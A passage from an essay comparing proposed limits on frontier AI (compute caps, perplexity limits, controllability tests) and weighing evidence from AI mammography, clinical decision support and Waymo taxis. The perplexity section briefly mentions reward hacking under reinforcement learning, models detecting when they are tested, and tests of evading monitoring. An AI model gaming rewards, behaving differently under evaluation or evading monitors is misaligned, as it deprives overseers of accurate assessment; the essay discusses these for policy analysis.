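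Tegmark's supporters can answer that control is what people care about, and that a rule based on design features will be out of date within a few years. That is a good reason to use controllability when approving products, but controllability is much less helpful for predicting which systems the policy would leave available. People can also misuse a system they control.

### Training compute

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose something easier to measure. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. It divides new training runs by size:

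- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

People could go on using existing models. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips and give inspectors continuing access to them, to check that the chips are running those models and not training new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

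The chip limit is so low because even a few chips can do a lot of training. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at the precision common in training. At half that rate, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore cross the lower threshold fairly easily but would struggle to cross the upper one.

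The upper threshold is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Clinics could keep using both, but nobody could train a replacement with as much computing. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need, and they think setting it too high would do enormous damage. They acknowledge that the agreement gives up beneficial capabilities.

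A limit on computing isn't enough, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of calculations. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without the factories, buildings and electricity that large numbers of chips need.

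News from Anthropic in December 2026 showed how much algorithms matter. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used far less compute than that. He said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June.

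In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller unmonitored ones may soon be enough to build something dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for Aguirre's cap than for MIRI's. Most of the year's Claude models used at most a tenth of the compute that Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP allows. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would still be almost a hundred times over MIRI's limit. But any fixed cap becomes more permissive each year as algorithms improve, so the coalition would have to keep lowering it or stop the algorithmic research.

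### Perplexity

OpenAI would instead use a measure of the model itself, its perplexity, which reflects how well it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen in training. If the model assigned probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ to the *N* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is the *N*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ).

Suppose a passage has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

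In November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. In ordinary perplexity, the whole drop is only from about 2.7 to 2.1. He expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

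He argues for perplexity as the measure because other tests become less useful over time. Researchers had largely exhausted the benchmarks for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity has remained informative. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

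On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the limits. To pass the first one, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. The proposal doesn't give a number for the first limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

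Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for completing tasks successfully, which can make it far more capable without changing its loss.

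OpenAI's models show the effect. The table gives figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

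A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Pachocki had already listed this weakness himself. He also conceded that companies use different test data, which makes their figures hard to compare.

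Zvi Mowshowitz found the same problem in OpenAI's history. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of OpenAI's progress through late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight (freely downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35–75%.

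If that carries over to the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace. That might be enough for people who want pacing, but not for anyone who wants a prohibition. Ivanov is unsure that it does carry over, especially since companies would put all their effort into methods the limit doesn't cover.

Kaplan sees a danger in that shift. If developers set up the rewards badly, reinforcement learning can teach a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended. In recent tests, Anthropic also found less misaligned behaviour in its larger models. According to IT之家, the automated misalignment score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pretraining could therefore keep companies working with models that behave worse. However, this evidence is rather weak because models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested.

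Companies could also cheat. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan would combine tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and audits by outsiders working inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. Ben Lorica, a technology writer, likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but regulators would have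 to use more judgement, and companies could dispute the results more easily.

### Whether tools stay tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, gives a reason to doubt any test that approves a system because it only gives advice. It argues that people will keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful. Agents have an economic advantage because a system that needs a person to approve every step is only as fast as that person, so a competitor who removes the person will usually win. Agents also learn better because they can choose what to examine, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

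The market in 2026 fits the first reason well. In June, Anthropic advertised a mid-priced model as "the most agentic Sonnet model yet", able to make plans, use browsers and run on its own, and made it the default for free users (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). An advertisement doesn't show how often customers use these abilities, but Anthropic's own growing reliance on agents also fits that reason.

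Kaplan's figures offer some support for the second reason. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same perplexity, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This is close to what Gwern predicted, although o3's training also made it better at answering questions, which is what a tool does.

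But people can resist the pressure. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. It has since backed away from full automation and now describes a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. There is little reason to turn mammography software into an agent, because its task is finished once it has scored the image. Gwern's argument is strongest for general-purpose models doing work with many steps, such as programming and research. A promise to sell such models only as tools will probably not last unless someone also controls what customers connect them to.

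### Four systems compared

The table applies the four tests to four kinds of system. The tests' proponents did not classify these examples, so the entries are inferences from the tests.

| System | Autonomy, generality and intelligence (Aguirre) | Shown to be controllable (Tegmark) | Training compute (Scher and colleagues) | Perplexity limit (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography reader | Passes: capable but narrow | Passes if trials establish its error rate and a radiologist can overrule it | Passes: almost certainly far below 10²² FLOP | Doesn't apply: it reads images |
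| Protein-structure model | Passes: superhuman at a small family of tasks | Probably passes, but a user could still design something harmful | Depends on its size | Doesn't apply in its usual form |
| Language-model assistant for clinicians | Needs close management: general and capable, but not autonomous | Unproven: nobody can guarantee what it will write | An existing model stays; no new one above 10²⁴ FLOP | Depends on the underlying model |
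| Agent that does AI research | Held back once it is strong in all three | Held back until its developer can guarantee limits on its actions | An existing model stays, but the rules would forbid much of its work | Same result as the assistant if both use the same model |

The clinicians' assistant and the research agent are the hardest pair to tell apart. A company could build both from one model, in which case their training compute and perplexity would be identical. Only tests of what a system does can distinguish them. MIRI's draft does so through its limits on research, not its FLOP threshold.

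The protein model shows the opposite problem. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale said it had used just over 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, which predicts and designs proteins. Aguirre's test would probably allow it, but under MIRI's draft nobody could train another model that size without an exception. Regulators could exempt biological models, but some of these are among the models people worry about most, because they might help someone design a pathogen.

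Even the mammography reader passes easily only while it remains separate software. If its supplier rebuilds it on a general-purpose model, as in the nurse's case, it could still pass Aguirre's and Tegmark's tests because of the job it does, but the compute and perplexity limits would apply to the underlying model.

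## What fast adoption has delivered in medicine and driving

Of the systems compared in that table, mammography software has the best evidence behind it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI points to a spot on an image and a doctor can quickly check it. The evidence is weaker for language models that advise on a whole consultation. Driverless taxis are a useful comparison because crashes are easier to count than the effects of better diagnoses.

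### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need both of them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to screening with or without AI. In the AI group:

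1. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists read the scan without the marks first and then turned them on.
4. For the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

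At least one radiologist therefore looked at every scan. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published in The Lancet. The table combines data from both papers with the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

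| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 29% more (9% to 51% more) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 12% fewer (35% fewer to 18% more) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Higher with AI (p = 0.031) |
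| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | None |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The researchers decide in advance how much worse they would accept. In MASAI the margin was 20%, so AI would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI passed narrowly.

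The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval was not entirely below 1. Lund University still titled its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant. A 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but it comes from a difference of 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size.

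The higher sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the other 65 must be tumours that would otherwise have been found later or never. Finding a tumour that would never have harmed the woman, known as overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity but also leads to needless treatment.

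Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and AI did not increase diagnoses of the lowest-grade tumours that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. But as Sánchez points out, MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. If radiologists find fewer cancers in the AI group in later screening rounds, the extra tumours were probably cancers found early.

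MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one country, but results from elsewhere mostly agree with its finding on detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while false positives fell. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

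*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and found a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55). The review advises against using this figure because the trials addressed different questions. In the Korean trial, for example, radiologists who already worked alone were given AI, and detection rose by 13.8%. How much a country gains from AI probably depends on how it reads mammograms now.

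### The cost of a year's delay

MASAI's rates allow a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Suppose that a country screening a million women a year introduces AI one year later than it could have, and that the Swedish results would hold there.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference between the groups as 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.70. The delay would therefore lead to about 210 additional interval cancers, though it could plausibly lead to as many as 700 or prevent as many as 280.

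Radiologists would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening that year (confidence interval roughly 500 to 2,300). Some of the women whose cancers weren't found would be diagnosed later and perhaps need harsher treatment, while others would avoid treatment they never needed. The trial can't show how many women belong in each group.

Radiologists would do about 2.07 million readings without AI and 1.15 million with it. The difference of about 920,000 readings is a year's work for 184 radiologists who each read 5,000 scans a year.

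The saving in time is the most certain of the three, although supporters of fast adoption more often talk about saving lives. To estimate how many deaths could be avoided among the 210 interval cancers, we would need to know how many of these women would have survived with an earlier diagnosis, which MASAI did not measure. Saving radiologists' time may also save lives if they use it to see other patients sooner, but that depends on the hospital. The calculation is therefore a good reason to avoid delay where radiologists are scarce, but it does not provide a number of deaths to compare with the risk of catastrophe.

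### AI advice in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried an AI tool with a broader use than mammography software. The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a full medical degree. As an officer fills in the patient's record, AI Consult checks it in the background and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to read a red alert before going on but doesn't have to follow it.

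*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, both of which had an interest in good results.

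*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

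These raw rates slightly favour care without AI. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues found that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because patients were split unevenly between the two groups at each clinic. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a benefit. In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

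The same trial again found better decisions on paper. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The odds that the panel judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher in the AI group. There are several likely reasons why patients did not clearly benefit:

- Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says that even much better reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly.
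- Officers often did not take the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%.
- Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there was less to improve than in a typical clinic.
- Two weeks is too short to see most of the benefit of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.

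The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If the true reduction in the odds is 23%, a similar trial would need roughly 40,000 to 50,000 patients to have a good chance of confirming it. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial of these outcomes would need more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend theirs.

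A Nigerian study suggests another explanation, that better notes may not mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics in Kano write a care plan for each patient, then revise it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection. They used 660 visits for objective comparisons but only 491 for the physicians' ratings, because an error had unblinded the physicians in earlier visits.

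The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the laboratory tests gave mixed results. With AI, health workers got fewer negative results on malaria tests but more on tests for the other two conditions. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

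This weakens the favourable findings from Kenya, which also relied on physicians reading records. A language model is very good at producing a complete and sensible-looking plan, but it can't account for a symptom that the health worker didn't record. But the Nigerian study does not rule out benefits. It tested a prototype with health workers who said they would normally refer 77% of these patients to a physician. Since physicians treated every patient, the study could not measure whether the advice would have changed patients' health.

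### Lost skills and misplaced trust

A doctor who works with AI every day may get worse at working without it. In a study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in 2025 at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When 19 experienced doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres adopted it, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

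Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a change in working habits could also explain the drop. A follow-up should have been a priority, but Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that measured the effect directly. The study is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence that doctors lose skills permanently.

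Even if the loss is real, AI may still do more good than harm. In two randomised trials of similar systems, AI increased the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If doctors gain that much with AI and lose 6 points without it, hospitals would have to leave AI off in roughly 60–70% of procedures before the loss outweighed the gain. This estimate combines figures from different hospitals and assumes skills don't decline further, but it suggests the danger is greatest where AI is available only some of the time, or where it could fail everywhere at once.

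Misplaced trust may be a more immediate problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a good product would, so the problem would be smaller in practice. But the experiment does show that letting radiologists overrule the software gives only partial protection.

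Hospitals can also adopt a poor product without noticing that it is poor. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not easily tell how often the model was wrong.

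### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes over the whole distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

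Waymo produced these figures itself, and the comparison depends on its choices. It takes human crash rates from police records, adjusts them to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Waymo also publishes the crash reports it used, so outsiders can check the work.

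The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. IIHS's president concludes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

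The Waymo comparison is not a randomised trial, but it directly counts injuries, which are the outcome people care about. The difference in injuries is so large that moderate errors in the comparison would not remove it. MASAI had stronger methods but could not show whether anyone lived longer.

The figures don't cover freeways, however, because Waymo left those out of its human benchmark. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends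 all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

On November 11, after incidents in construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways and called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until the company shows that it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said the incidents involved no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended freeway rides in other states.

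Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was still falling. The low crash rate and the ban are compatible, because cars can be much safer than people on average and still handle one unusual situation badly. Road workers in a closed lane have good reason to care more about that situation than about the average. Every car in a fleet may also misread a closure in the same way, while a human driver's misreading is usually an isolated mistake. But the regulator could withdraw permission for freeways within a week and leave the service on city streets running.

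### What "beneficial" can mean before outcome data exist

If a tool counts as beneficial only with proof that it saves lives, none of the medical tools above qualifies yet. That proof also takes a long time. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The Kenyan trial tested a 2025 version of GPT-4o, and much more capable models were available by the time its results came out. A clinic that waits for final evidence on a product may no longer be able to buy it.

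A more practical standard is that a tool should do a useful job about as well as the existing method and save something people need. AI-supported mammography meets this standard in Sweden, where it nearly halved the work of reading scans while interval cancers stayed within the margin. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt it, which seems reasonable even though nobody has shown that it reduces deaths.

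The case for AI Consult is less clear. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The trial found no sign of harm, but it was too small to detect rare harms. A clinic has to decide whether to use the tool, and on these figures using it looks sensible. But the clinic shouldn't tell patients that AI will make them better, and campaigners shouldn't count patients at clinics without the tool as victims of delay.

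A system also has to be judged beneficial for a particular use. Waymo's cars have been beneficial on the city streets where they have driven millions of miles, but that doesn't show that they are ready for freeways. MASAI supports using AI to decide which scans need a second radiologist, but not letting AI dismiss scans that no radiologist has seen or letting a language model advise on treatment. Approval rules determine how much evidence a maker needs before selling a medical product, but measurement has to continue afterwards. Hospitals should also periodically check how well their doctors do without AI, since the Polish study suggests that this can change within months.

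Fast adoption can produce the missing evidence if health services plan for it. Few of them can equip every clinic at once, so some patients will have to wait anyway. If a health service picks the first clinics at random, it can compare their patients with those at the clinics still waiting, without delaying anyone further.

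## Whether the benefits depend on the most advanced systems

Breast-screening software, AI Consult and Waymo's cars all work without superhuman AI, so a ban on superintelligence would not take them away. People disagree about whether new treatments need more advanced systems. Some expect narrow tools to be enough to find them, while others think most of the benefit would come from general agents that can run research themselves. If general agents are needed, caution about superhuman systems will delay cures. Fast adoption may also undermine caution, because revenue from customers can help fund stronger frontier models.

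### The case for narrow tools

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the usual example of a narrow system with large benefits. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Most drugs work by attaching to proteins, so researchers want to know protein shapes, but working out one in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold produced these results without being able to plan an experiment, use a browser or run a company.

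In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky says people who want cures have three alternatives to superintelligence. Ordinary biomedical research can continue, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines. Narrow AI can speed up that research. Doctors can also preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

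Yudkowsky grants that smarter-than-human AI could bring cures far faster if it did what people wanted. He opposes building it now because he expects it to kill everyone, including the patients. So his answer shows that medical research doesn't have to stop, but he doesn't estimate how much slower it would be. Brain preservation is the weakest of his alternatives. Nobody has revived a preserved person, and he suggests that doing so would take the sort of AI that could offer immortality, which is the sort he wants to postpone.

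Biologists already use general-purpose AI as well as narrow tools. The research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using large language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold (*Data Insights*). The figure doesn't show how much the language models contributed, since some researchers may have used them only to polish their English. But a policy that allowed only narrow AI would take away a tool many biologists use, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave it available.

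### The case for general agents

Supporters of general agents point out that medical advances depend on the rest of the economy. A bigger medical research budget in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed other industries, including one that could liquefy helium on a large scale. Likewise, a better protein model doesn't build a factory, recruit patients for a trial or deliver a drug to a village clinic. Agents that could do many different jobs might help with all of these, but their range of abilities would also make them more dangerous.

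The best-known forecast of what such agents could do for medicine is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory robots and run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Critics often say that AI can analyse biological data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool for analysis, whereas he means a virtual biologist that chooses and runs the experiments.

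His argument has three steps:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The gene-editing method CRISPR is an example.
2. Talent limits these discoveries more than laboratory time does. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes on small budgets. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a general gene-editing tool.
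3. Powerful AI could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and people would get 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei does not think intelligence can do everything. He lists five things that limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might not do much better.
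- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.** For example, only so many transistors fit on a chip before they become unreliable.

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell models that replace slow animal experiments. The limits are why he predicts a tenfold acceleration and is very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year.

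The second step is the weakest. Researchers may have needed other tools, such as cheap genome sequencing, before they could develop CRISPR, even though it looks overdue in hindsight. Some scientists may make several discoveries partly because success brings them money and staff. Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and nobody has measured how many discoveries a large increase in research talent would produce.

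Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear. An AI system can check a step in a proof within seconds, which helps to explain how OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. A cancer researcher may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. Mukunda also notes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

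That comparison is weak evidence about timing, because the cheapest part of a project can still be what delays it. The point about feedback is stronger. AI's success in mathematics shows that it can produce new ideas, but not that medicine will advance at the same speed. Amodei agrees that these bottlenecks exist and disagrees with Mukunda mainly about how much they matter.

Thayer, the policy adviser who proposed the cancer deadline, asks in Townhall which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Amodei's essay. That is a fair question for anyone who promised quick cures, but Amodei's 5-to-10-year timeline starts only once powerful AI exists. Even a perfect drug designed on the day the essay came out would probably still be in trials.

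### Rentosertib and the length of clinical trials

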